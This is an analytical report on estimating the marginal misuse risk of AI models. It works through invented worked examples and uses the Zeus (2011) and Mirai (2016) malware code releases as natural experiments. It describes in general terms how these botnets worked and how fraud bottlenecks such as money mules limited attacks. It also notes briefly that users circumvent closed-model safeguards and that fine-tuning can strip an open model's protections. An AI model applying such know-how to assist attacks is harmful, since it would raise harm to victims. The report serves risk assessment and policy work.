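# Marginal risk of AI assistance when harmful capabilities are already publicly available

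## What marginal risk means and how it is estimated

The marginal risk of an AI system is the expected harm with that system available minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The concept is used mostly in debates about misuse, and it matters most when an AI system helps with something people can already do by other means. Criminals can download leaked malware, security researchers publish exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a machine or control over it), libraries stock microbiology textbooks, and developers have already released many AI models. These resources lead to some harm whether or not a new model appears, and that harm should not count against the new model. The difficulty is estimating how much harm to subtract.

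One side of the debate holds that the help AI models give is already available on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted that language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that people can find the same information online without a language model. Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren argued that progress in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has made moot the debate over restricting Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

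The other side replies that having access to information doesn't mean being able to use it. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, accepts that the information is often online already, but argues that people lack an easy way to put it to use. It compares them to "vibe coders", people with little programming knowledge who now build apps by describing what they want to an AI model. Free programming tutorials had been online for decades, but few of these people had built an app from one.

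Both sides are making claims about the size of the same difference, and either can be right about a particular harm.

### Four factors of expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

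As an invented example, suppose that without an AI system, 200 actors each attempt some fraud 5 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $1 million of harm a year. With the system available, 20 more people take up the fraud, and each actor makes 10 attempts a year because the AI does part of the work. The success rate is still 2 percent, so 44 of the 2,200 attempts succeed and the harm rises to $2.2 million. The marginal risk is $1.2 million a year, all of it from the additional attempts.

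The extra actors alone would have added $100,000 and the extra attempts alone $1 million. The remaining $100,000 arises because the new actors also make ten attempts each. Murray and colleagues divide this kind of remainder among the factors by comparing their logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Attempts per actor doubled and the number of actors grew by a tenth, so on this measure attempts account for about 88 percent of the increase and actors for about 12 percent. The claim that something is "already available" is mainly about who could try, and doesn't establish how often they try or how well they do.

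Averages can mislead here because groups of actors differ in skill. If the 20 newcomers are less skilled and succeed only 1 percent of the time, their share of the harm halves and the marginal risk falls to $1.1 million. An analyst therefore has to assess each group separately. Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios for this reason, ranging from hobbyists who send scam emails to leading states engaged in espionage.

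The risk without AI needs its own estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, bases this estimate on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, which outside experts then check. For the cyber scenarios, most of these statistics came from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, language models generated the estimates in place of experts.

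AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never attempts per actor, the dominant factor in the invented example above. These results deserve only modest weight. The team picked scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results don't represent cybercrime in general. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline data did. Where human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their method is more useful for locating disagreements, since two experts who differ about total harm can see which factor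 they differ about.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the result in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, harm more than doubles, but the sum is $1.2 million, whereas a 1 percent rise in a crime that costs $10 billion a year would add $100 million.

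### The choice of baseline

The baseline is the situation the analyst compares the AI system with. Suppose again that a new open-weight model brings the yearly harm to $2.2 million. The figures below are invented, and only the amount to subtract changes from row to row.

| Baseline | Harm under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, with crime at its earlier level | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
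| Today's internet search, without AI | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| A closed model with safeguards | $1.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Existing open-weight models | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can add safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. How much misuse these prevent is an empirical question. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users get around safeguards on closed models too. If they do so easily, the third row moves toward the fourth.

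All four answers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A government that wants to know how AI as a whole has affected crime needs the first row. A company deciding whether to publish a model much like ones already in circulation has reason to look at the last row, and a company choosing between open and closed release needs the third. It is a mistake to calculate one row and draw a conclusion that only another row could support.

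The baseline used to measure marginal risk varies in practice. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines for advanced AI models, including human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. According to GovAI, some companies have also begun to compare their models with competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into pre-AI ones, which exclude modern AI systems, and post-AI ones, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type they meant.

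*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This principle is easier to apply to trains than to AI because the state of the art in trains changes slowly. Open-weight AI models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A closed model can therefore look clearly more dangerous than the open models available at its release but unremarkable compared with those available a year later, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Critics object that a rising baseline lets total harm grow in small steps, and *Marginal Risk is BS* adds that one developer's recklessness does not excuse another's.

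Users of an open-weight model can train it further, which can remove its safety protections. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore holds that a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later, and it favours fixed triggers for repeating the comparison.

### Degrees of availability

Counterfactual availability is how easily the same actors could get the same help if the AI system did not provide it. It is a matter of degree, though people often treat it as yes-or-no. A file on a public website may be out of reach for most people who want to use it. They first have to find it, perhaps on a forum in a language they do not read. They also have to trust it, though a stranger's free malware may well infect the person who runs it. Old code usually needs adapting to a new target, and a beginner needs someone to ask when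 it fails.

Some people give up at each of these hurdles, and the losses compound. If half of those who reach each of the four hurdles give up, one in sixteen gets through them all. If an AI assistant raises the share who pass each hurdle to 80 percent, about 41 percent get through, more than six times as many. These percentages are invented, but they show how an assistant can add substantial risk even when the file is already public. A free download eliminates the price of a tool but only some of the time, expertise and operational effort that an attack requires, and the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will reduce all three.

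Kapoor and colleagues examined two real cases and reached different conclusions about them. The first was the making of sexual images of people without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, and in 2020 researchers reported that a chatbot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 such images. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because one person with some skill can adapt an open model to depict a specific individual, and people with no skill can then use the adapted model.

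Kapoor and colleagues' second case was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use both these tools and the new models. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in this case, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Their judgment depends on that assumption, and Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, describe a dramatic improvement during 2026 in models' ability to develop exploits.

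### Bottlenecks

Even a tool that everyone can use may not change the number of attacks, because an attack has several steps and the scarcest input, the bottleneck, limits how many take place.

In a hypothetical market for banking fraud, each campaign needs malware, infected computers and people who turn stolen balances into cash. There is enough malware for 500 campaigns a year, enough infected computers for 300 and enough cashing-out capacity for 100, so the market produces 100 campaigns. If someone gives the malware away, the market still produces 100, because malware wasn't the limit. In a second market, there is enough malware for 50 campaigns a year, enough infected computers for 3,000 and enough cashing-out capacity for 2,000. Giving the malware away there raises the number of campaigns from 50 to 2,000, at which point cashing out becomes the limit.

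The same code therefore adds no campaigns in one market and 1,950 in the other, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the code. The first case resembles the 2011 leak of the Zeus banking malware's source code, after which attacks did not jump. Free software can still increase attack variety (the number of different tools, operators, methods or targets) while attack volume (the number of attacks in a period) stays flat. Counting new malware variants would then make the threat appear to grow even though the number of victims had not changed.

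Real limits are more gradual than these. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes diminishing returns, where a criminal who can write more scam emails finds it steadily harder to find promising targets. Other limits are unrelated to capacity. More attempts give defenders more chances to notice and block the method, and some groups hold back for fear of prosecution. A rise in attacks can also push victims and software makers to improve their security. These factors tend to reduce the effect of any one improvement on the attackers' side.

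However, the Golden Gate Institute expects a large effect once several AI capabilities together relieve all the scarce steps. In the first market, unlimited software alone or unlimited infections alone would add no campaigns, while unlimited cashing out alone would raise the number from 100 to 300. Relieving all three steps would remove every limit in the example. An evaluator who tests an AI system one step at a time and multiplies or adds up the results could miss most of the combined effect.

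AI is most likely to ease several steps at once by reducing the need for human labour, because so many steps require it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats human labour as a bottleneck that AI could ease, leading to far more attacks. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study were more cautious about attack numbers, pointing to the infrastructure that attackers need and the growing risk of attracting the police. Both views may be correct for different types of crime.

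### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

The paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did much to make "marginal risk" a standard term in the debate about open models. An earlier policy brief had already urged people to think about these models relative to closed models or older technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. The 2024 paper turned that advice into a procedure with six steps. For a given kind of misuse, the analyst should:

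1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws;
4. present evidence of the marginal risk that open models bring;
5. assess how easily society could defend against that added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

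Steps 2 and 3 establish the baseline, and step 4 measures how much risk AI assistance adds to it. Step 5 accounts for how defenders respond, since they may use the same models to build better detectors.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six incomplete. The studies were weakest on step 4, the evidence of marginal risk itself, which four lacked and two provided only in part.

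| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Absent | How such emails would get past existing protections |
| Malware | Absent | Real incidents; comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Absent | The cost of spreading content, and its effect on readers |
| Biological weapons | Absent | Comparison with information on the internet |
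| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Sexual images without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Complete | None |

The disinformation study gave sound evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but its analysis was incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues replied that distribution, which includes maintaining false accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs much more than writing. If so, the bottleneck argument applies again, and even a large saving on writing changes little. The one complete study started from a measured baseline: photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums it examined. It then traced most of the computer-generated material to a single family of open models and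 explained why existing defences would not work well against it.

A gap in a study is not evidence that a model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete studies were not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate an increased risk. The sample was also small, with seven studies, one per topic. More than two years later, however, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

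A developer cannot decide whether to release a model from the six steps alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps include no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### Leaks of attack tools as evidence

Nobody can directly observe the baseline for most AI systems, because new models arrive every few months, their abilities overlap, and criminals do not report which ones they use. A leak of attack code is easier to study because it makes a scarce or expensive tool free to everyone on a known date, so researchers can count attacks before and after. This makes the leak a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare outcomes with and without the change. Halstead and Righetti use the term for the 2017 leak of US National Security Agency exploits, which attackers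 built into two destructive worms within two months. They think this speed, along with other evidence, indicates that the exploits had been the bottleneck.

One important weakness in the analogy with AI is that leaked code is fixed, whereas a model can explain code to a beginner or rewrite it for a different target. Leaked code becomes less useful as software makers repair the flaws it relies on, while a model's successor will probably be better at both explaining and adapting. Leaked code also reaches defenders on the same day as attackers, but an exploit that a model writes for one criminal may stay private until its first use. Halstead and Righetti keep their own analysis close to the historical cases by leaving out worms that change their code after release.

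Other differences make a leak more dangerous than AI assistance. The agency's exploits were finished and of very high quality, which a given model's work may not match, and no one can add refusals or monitoring to leaked code. If attacks rise sharply after a leak, we can conclude that the tool was scarce, so an AI system that supplied an equally good one without effective safeguards would probably have a similar effect. If attacks stay level, we can conclude only that this tool was not the bottleneck, and an AI system might still help attackers overcome whatever was limiting them.

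## The Zeus banking malware leak of 2011

Zeus was a malware kit that criminals used mainly to steal money from online bank accounts. It appeared around 2006 and became the most widespread banking malware of its time. Once on a victim's Windows computer, it attached itself to the web browser, recorded passwords and changed what the victim saw on a bank's website. It could add a box asking for a PIN to a login page, or show a false balance to hide a completed transfer. The infected computers under one operator's control formed a botnet. They downloaded a configuration file from the operator's server, listing which websites to target and what to change on them.

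Even before the leak, a criminal could set up a Zeus botnet without writing any malware. The kit contained a builder, which produced ready-to-use malware from the buyer's settings, and a control panel for managing the infected computers. It cost roughly $5,000, according to *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware* (Rashid, 2011), but a beginner could get some version of Zeus for free. The developers gave away older or more limited versions to attract buyers, and pirated copies were also freely available, according to *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015).

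In October 2010, Krebs on Security's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* reported rumours that the author of Zeus, known as Slavik, was giving up the kit and had passed its source code to the developer of SpyEye, a rival kit. Someone with the source code can change how Zeus works, rather than just make copies with different settings, which is all the builder allows. Slavik did stop supporting the public kit, but stayed on as a leader of a closed criminal group that used a private version.

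By March 2011, sellers were offering the source code on at least two underground forums. In early May, the Danish security company CSIS found the complete code on several forums, free to download. The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011) reprinted the announcement in which CSIS confirmed that the code produced working malware.

Security firms expected the leak to bring more attackers and more attacks. In *Zeus source code leaked* (2011), Virus Bulletin expected malware writers to develop the code further and thought the threat could become bigger and more widespread. A researcher at Blue Coat Systems told Rashid that the volume of online threats would probably rise now that less experienced criminals had high-quality malware. An ESET researcher said the leak had lowered the barrier to entry, since any junior programmer could copy parts of Zeus into a new program.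 Kevin Stevens of Trend Micro, however, said the code was not so easy to find that any kid could get it.

### Botnets and targets before and after the leak

In *Why Them?* (2014), Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues tested the forecast with data from the Dutch security firm Fox-IT. The firm had captured 144,625 suspected configuration files by letting Zeus infect decoy computers and by running programs that imitated an infected computer. About 11,000 of the files, dating from January 2009 to March 2013, showed which websites the attackers were targeting. These files named 2,412 domains in 92 countries. About three quarters of the domains that the team could assign to an industry belonged to financial companies.

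The attackers were harder to count. Each botnet used its own encryption key, so Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues treated every distinct key as one botnet and found 2,131 of them. This is only a rough measure of the number of attackers, because one criminal could run several botnets, and an operator whose botnet had been shut down would usually start again with a new key. Most of the botnets were also very short-lived. Of the total, 1,315 were each seen on only one day, and only 274 lasted 105 days or more.

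| When seen | Botnets | Domains attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Only before May 2011 | 1,334 | 786 |
| Both before and after | 87 | 949 |
| Only after May 2011 | 712 | 519 |

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues compared monthly rates because the period before the leak was longer (28 months against 22). They report 48 new botnets a month before the leak and 33 after it, although 712 botnets over 22 months is closer to 32. With either figure, the rate fell by about a third. The calculation leaves out the 87 botnets active in both periods. These all started before the leak, so including them would make the fall slightly larger.

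The domain figures are weaker evidence. The column adds up to 2,254, which leaves 158 of the 2,412 domains unaccounted for. If most of those belonged to the later period, the monthly rate of newly attacked domains would have risen slightly instead of falling. The number of domains under attack in any one month is more informative. It averaged 601 over the whole period, and about 119 of these were new targets, which attackers had never tried or had tried only briefly some months earlier. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues describe a ceiling on this number that stayed in place after the leak. The monthly totals varied below that ceiling, with a standard deviation of 172, so ordinary variation could hide a small effect of the leak, though a doubling would have been hard to miss.

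### Why free code did not bring a surge

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues concluded that the malware was not the bottleneck. Their main suggestion was money mules, who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and send it on to the criminals for a commission. Without a mule, a criminal who controls a victim's account may still have no safe way to get the money out.

Mules are hard to recruit in bulk. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes how criminals recruited them through spam emails advertising work from home, often without the recruits knowing what they were joining. A mule usually had to live in the same country or area as the victim, so each new target country required its own recruits. Larger thefts needed company accounts that could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars without arousing suspicion. Sandee found several such accounts in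 two Chinese towns on the Russian border, where associates of one Zeus group had opened companies that posed as trading or shipping firms. The leaked code provided neither mules nor company accounts. By contrast, the Mirai botnet code, released in 2016, was used to knock websites offline, which requires no mules.

The security architect of a multinational bank told Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues that the bank treated money mules as the attackers' most expensive and most vulnerable resource. The bank no longer blocked fraudulent transfers immediately. It tracked each one until it could identify the mule and then ended the attack, so the criminals lost a mule with every attempt. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues similarly suggested that defenders in general might do better to target other parts of the fraud than to disrupt the malware trade.

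The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues did not count mules. They suggested mules as one possible bottleneck and mentioned others, such as the need for a criminal to take over a victim's banking session while it was still open. They also cited an argument by the security economists Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley that an attack stops being profitable when too few people fall for it. Each of these would produce the same flat trend in the data.

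Even before the leak, the price of code does not seem to have deterred attackers. The configuration files contained more than a million entries with code for altering web pages, and most of it was copied. Each piece of code appeared 27 times on average, and only about 1 percent appeared just once. Successive attacks on the same web address used code that was more than 90 percent similar. Newcomers could therefore have relied on small changes to other people's code, in 2009 as much as in 2012. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues inferred that attackers were sharing, selling or stealing code, and that low entry barriers did not lead to more attacks.

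Free code may still be difficult to use. In *Configuring Zeus* (2017), Hutchings and Clayton studied 65 posts about setting up Zeus from nine criminal forums, dating from November 2008 to October 2012. Many came from people who were stuck. Some had a builder but no configuration file, and others had infected a test computer that didn't appear in their control panel. Several questions got no answer. Hutchings and Clayton suggest that the complex configuration files limited how many websites criminals attacked.

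After the leak, one forum member described trying to get the code to work on a home computer. The malware seemed to infect the computer, but the computer did not appear in the control panel, and the writer proposed that forum members pool their ideas. In another post, a seller offered a complete Zeus installation for $250, including hosting, a tutorial and 1,000 infected computers, with a charge of $50 for each month after the first. The malware was free by then, so buyers were paying for the labour, the infrastructure and the infections.

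Sixty-five posts cannot show how common these difficulties were. Experienced criminals seldom ask for help in public, and Hutchings and Clayton acknowledge that their sample may consist mostly of beginners. The posts do show that some people who had the code still could not use it, a distinction between access and ability that recurs in the debate about AI.

A lack of skill and a shortage of mules could each explain why the number of new botnets did not rise, but they have different implications for AI. An assistant able to answer the forum members' questions would have removed the skill obstacle and done little about the shortage of mules. The $250 offer slightly favours the mule explanation, because cheap ready-made installations should have let many people start botnets if only a lack of skill had been stopping them. But this is a single advertisement, on a forum where sellers often cheated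 buyers, and the two obstacles may well have operated together.

### Whether the data missed a rise

Some security companies reported more Zeus activity in late 2011. In its report on August 2011, Fortinet ranked a newly discovered Zeus variant as the second most active malware, and its security strategist linked the surge to the leak. Trusteer, which made software to protect online banking, agreed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusteer says Zeus' arrival as number two malware threat direct result*. FireEye noted an increase in new variants in its *Advanced Threat Report* for the second half of 2011 and speculated that the leak had caused it.

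These reports can be accurate without contradicting Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, because the companies measured different things. A variant can climb a ranking of malware activity when one operator spreads it widely, even if no new operators have arrived. FireEye's observation was about the number of variants. Symantec's *The World of Financial Trojans* stated in 2013 that banking malware had become dramatically more prevalent over the years, but that claim covers every family over a long period, so it is weak evidence of the effect of one leak.

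The larger problem is that criminals may have moved to malware built from the leaked code. Two such kits, ICE IX and Citadel, went on sale after the leak. A criminal who switched from Zeus to Citadel could keep robbing banks but would no longer appear in a count of Zeus botnets. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues state that only a small percentage of their configuration files came from the newer variants, and explain that many of these became active during 2012. Citadel also used different encryption from Zeus. The team had to discard any file it could not decrypt, so the roughly 134,000 files it left out may include some of Citadel's.

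Figures from Dell SecureWorks (2014) help to judge how much this matters. In the samples it analysed in 2013, it found 542 encryption keys for Zeus, 311 for Citadel and 92 for ICE IX. The two newer kits thus had 403 keys, or about 74 for every 100 Zeus keys. If this ratio held for all 22 months after the leak, and Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues missed every Citadel and ICE IX botnet, the true rate would be about 56 new botnets a month, compared with 48 before the leak. If the newer kits had no botnets before January 2012 and matched that ratio from then on, the rate would be about 49.

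This rough calculation applies one company's figures for 2013 to another company's data from earlier years. It still casts doubt on the reported fall of a third, because criminals switching to other kits could explain all of it. But even the first assumption, which is generous because Citadel and ICE IX were still new for much of the period, gives a rise of less than a fifth. The data are consistent with a modest increase in botnets or none, but do not support a surge.

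The number of botnets is also a poor guide to how much money was stolen. GameOver Zeus, a version that appeared in the second half of 2011, connected infected computers to one another instead of to a central server, which made it much harder to shut down. According to Sandee, up to 27 botnets shared this network, fewer than the number of new Zeus botnets in an average month after the leak. Yet the network had around 200,000 infected computers at any one time, and Sandee attributes an estimated $100 million of losses to the group behind it. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) reports that individual thefts ranged from $10,000 to $6.9 million.

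Sources disagree on whether those losses resulted from the leak. CERT Polska (2013) described GameOver as one of the variants that followed it, and Hutchings and Clayton also list it among the products of the leaked code. Sandee traces it instead to the private version that Slavik's group was already using in 2010. Many of GameOver's botnets predated it, and the group moved their infected computers to the new version with an update. Sandee's account is more convincing because it draws on the group's own builder and control systems and explains where the infected computers came from. If it is right, the most damaging Zeus operation did not depend on the leak, and its losses belong in the baseline.

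### The missing comparison

Comparing the periods before and after the leak would isolate its effect only if nothing else had changed. Slavik stopped supporting the public kit in late 2010, which gave customers a reason to move to SpyEye. In October 2010, Microsoft's free malware removal tool began detecting Zeus, and it cleaned almost half a million computers in the first month. Both events would probably have reduced the number of Zeus botnets in 2011 even without the leak.

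The leak may therefore have slowed Zeus's decline. Suppose that without it, criminals would have started only 20 new Zeus botnets a month (an invented figure). Then 13 of the 33 they did start each month would be due to the leak, even though the total had fallen. To check this, researchers would need a control group, such as botnets using similar banking malware whose code had not leaked. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues did not have one.

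*Online Banking Fraud Mitigation*, Tajalizadehkhoob's 2013 thesis using the same data, found that the number of active botnets fell from mid-2011 and suggested that takedowns might be the reason. The 2014 paper is more sceptical of this explanation because the decline began well before Microsoft's main legal operation against Zeus in March 2012, and activity recovered soon after it.

The leak was also less sudden than its date suggests. The code had been on sale since March, and Stevens told Rashid that it had been circulating among various groups for more than a month before it became widely available. Older versions were also already free, so access changed less in May 2011 than it would have if the price had simply dropped from $5,000 to nothing. This makes a small effect on the number of attacks less surprising, and weaker evidence about what happens when a truly scarce tool becomes free.

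### More kinds of malware

The leak had a clearer effect on the variety of attacks. Criminals could already run Zeus with a builder, but with the source code they could also turn it into new products. ICE IX and Citadel both corrected the original code and added features. Citadel's developers let customers propose improvements, and added support for the Chrome browser, video recording of victims' screens and a way to stop infected computers from reaching antivirus websites. Sandee lists a third popular kit, KINS, and mentions variants that generated fake clicks on advertisements instead of robbing banks. According to Dell SecureWorks, nearly every banking trojan contained features of Zeus by 2014.

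The leak did not cause all of this. The ROOTCON talk *Zeus God Of All Cyber Theft* credited the leaked code with improving SpyEye, but SpyEye's developer had reportedly received the code from Slavik months before the leak. Sandee also notes that several variants appeared in late 2010, when more than one person evidently already had the source code, and that their number increased after the code became public.

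Attackers also changed their targets, though not necessarily because of the leak. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that seven countries were targeted only in 2009 and 17 others only in 2012, while the overall number of targets stayed about level. They interpret this as trial and error by a limited group of criminals who gave up old targets as they took on new ones.

Greater variety can increase expected harm even when the number of attacks stays the same. A kit that hides better from antivirus software may succeed more often. New features could also increase the damage from each successful attack. Citadel, for example, let its users also make money by installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

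## The Mirai botnet code release of 2016

Mirai was malware that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to knock websites and game servers offline. Many of these devices still had their factory-set username and password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) describes how it spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, and when another device answered, it tried factory logins from a built-in list of 62. If a login worked, the infected device reported the new device to the operator's server, and a separate program installed Mirai there. When the operator named a target, the infected devices all sent it traffic at once until it could no longer serve its real visitors, which is known as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

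Three people built Mirai in 2016, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. Two of them ran a company that sold DDoS protection to Minecraft server operators, and they attacked servers themselves to create demand. They also rented out attack time. In September their botnet hit the French hosting company OVH and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity. On 30 September one of the three published the source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai.

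In the forum post, which KrebsOnSecurity (2016) quoted, Anna-senpai wrote that too many people were now watching this kind of botnet. Internet providers had begun cleaning up infected devices, and Mirai had shrunk from a peak of 380,000 devices to about 300,000. KrebsOnSecurity suspected another motive, since having the code would no longer incriminate its author once everyone could download it. The release came when such attacks were in the news and defenders had started to respond, and both could have changed the number of attacks even if the code had stayed private.

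Similar malware was already in circulation. BASHLITE broke into the same kinds of devices by the same method, and the telecommunications company Level 3 told KrebsOnSecurity that BASHLITE controlled nearly a million of them. In September 2016, this was a reason to doubt that the release would add much risk. Level 3's chief security officer, Dale Drew, nevertheless told Fortune (2016) that the code would "undoubtedly enable a surge in botnet operators".

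### New operators

Antonakakis and colleagues tracked Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017. They monitored 4.7 million unused internet addresses, which should receive no legitimate traffic, and recognised Mirai's scans by a quirk in how it built them. They collected 1,028 samples of the malware from decoy devices and a malware repository. They extracted the names and addresses of control servers from these samples, then used internet address records to work out which servers shared infrastructure. The network company Akamai contributed a log of attack commands, collected by a program that posed as an infected device.

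The control servers fell into 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure with one another. Antonakakis and colleagues could not prove that each cluster had a different operator, but some operators were clearly rivals. Of the 484 control-server addresses in Akamai's log, 47 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

Infected devices had to look up the address of their control server, so the number of lookups at one large US internet provider gives a rough idea of each cluster's size. The three largest clusters were these:

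| Cluster | Peak lookups in a day | Known targets | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Dyn, gaming services | None found |
| 1 | 58,335 | KrebsOnSecurity, OVH | The authors' own botnet |
| 2 | 36,378 | Lonestar Cell | New router exploit and other additions |

Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. When cluster 6 attacked it on 21 October, three weeks after the release, users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The same botnet was attacking PlayStation, Xbox Live and other gaming services that day, and the addresses it hit at Dyn belonged to PlayStation's name servers.

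Cluster 6 did all this with code that showed no sign of further development, so an operator evidently did not need to improve Mirai to do serious damage with it. Cluster 23 kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 clusters by lookups.

The attacks on KrebsOnSecurity and OVH came before the release, so they belong in the baseline. The release is more likely to have contributed to the attack on Dyn, though the attacker might otherwise have used BASHLITE or rented an attack. But BASHLITE had infected a great many devices without becoming a high-profile threat, which suggests that Mirai's faster scanning and longer password list made a real difference.

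The count of 33 clusters probably overstates the number of new attackers. Before the release, only Mirai's creators and anyone they shared the code with could run a Mirai botnet, so almost any use of the public code would have raised the count. A criminal who switched from BASHLITE to Mirai, for example, would have raised it without adding to the number of attackers. Switching had the opposite effect in the Zeus data, because criminals who moved to Citadel disappeared from the count. Correcting for this would require counting the operators of all such botnets before and after September 2016, but Antonakakis and colleagues tracked only Mirai.

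### The number of infected devices

The Mirai botnet had 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

The peak came partly from an exploit added after the code's release. On 26 November, devices infected with new variants began scanning for a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The flaw let attackers take over routers they could not get into with the password list. Censys reports that the exploit knocked offline more than 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. The company soon repaired its routers, and the number of infections fell again.

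The release supplied a complete system for finding, infecting and controlling devices, but Mirai could not have reached those routers without the exploit that somebody else added. That person would have had to build or borrow such a system if Mirai had not been available. The harm came from combining the two, so it makes little sense to assign all of it to either one.

Level 3 reported a much faster effect. According to Threatpost, it said about two weeks after the release that the number of infected devices had more than doubled, from 213,000 to 493,000. Level 3 cautioned that its view was incomplete and that the true number might be higher, a caveat Colon also noted in *Mirai Malware Infections Skyrocket Following Source Code Release*. Antonakakis and colleagues saw no such doubling in October.

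The two counts probably differ because the teams counted differently. According to a passage from Level 3's announcement quoted by Pindrop, the company started from known control servers, identified the devices that contacted them, and used those devices to find more servers. It reported that new Mirai botnets had "accumulated" another 280,000 devices, which it added to the earlier 213,000. If this was a running total, it could include devices that had since dropped out, and could count a device twice when its internet address changed or a second operator captured it. The total would also grow as Level 3 discovered more servers.

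Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. Counting addresses can greatly overstate the number of infected devices because a device's address can change. Over seven months, the team received Mirai scans from 55.4 million addresses, but no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at any one time. The hourly count is the better measure of the infected population, and it suggests that in the first two months the release mostly divided an existing pool of devices among more operators.

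Internet providers seem to have caused much of the later decline. Between 21 September and late February, the number of infected devices fell by 38,589, or 98.5 percent, at Telefónica Colombia and by at least 80 percent at two other large networks. Such steep falls in particular networks are hard to explain by criminals losing interest.

### Attack volume and variety

After removing repeated commands, Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims in Akamai's five-month log, or about 98 attacks a day. The most frequent victim was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, which cluster 2 attacked 616 times.

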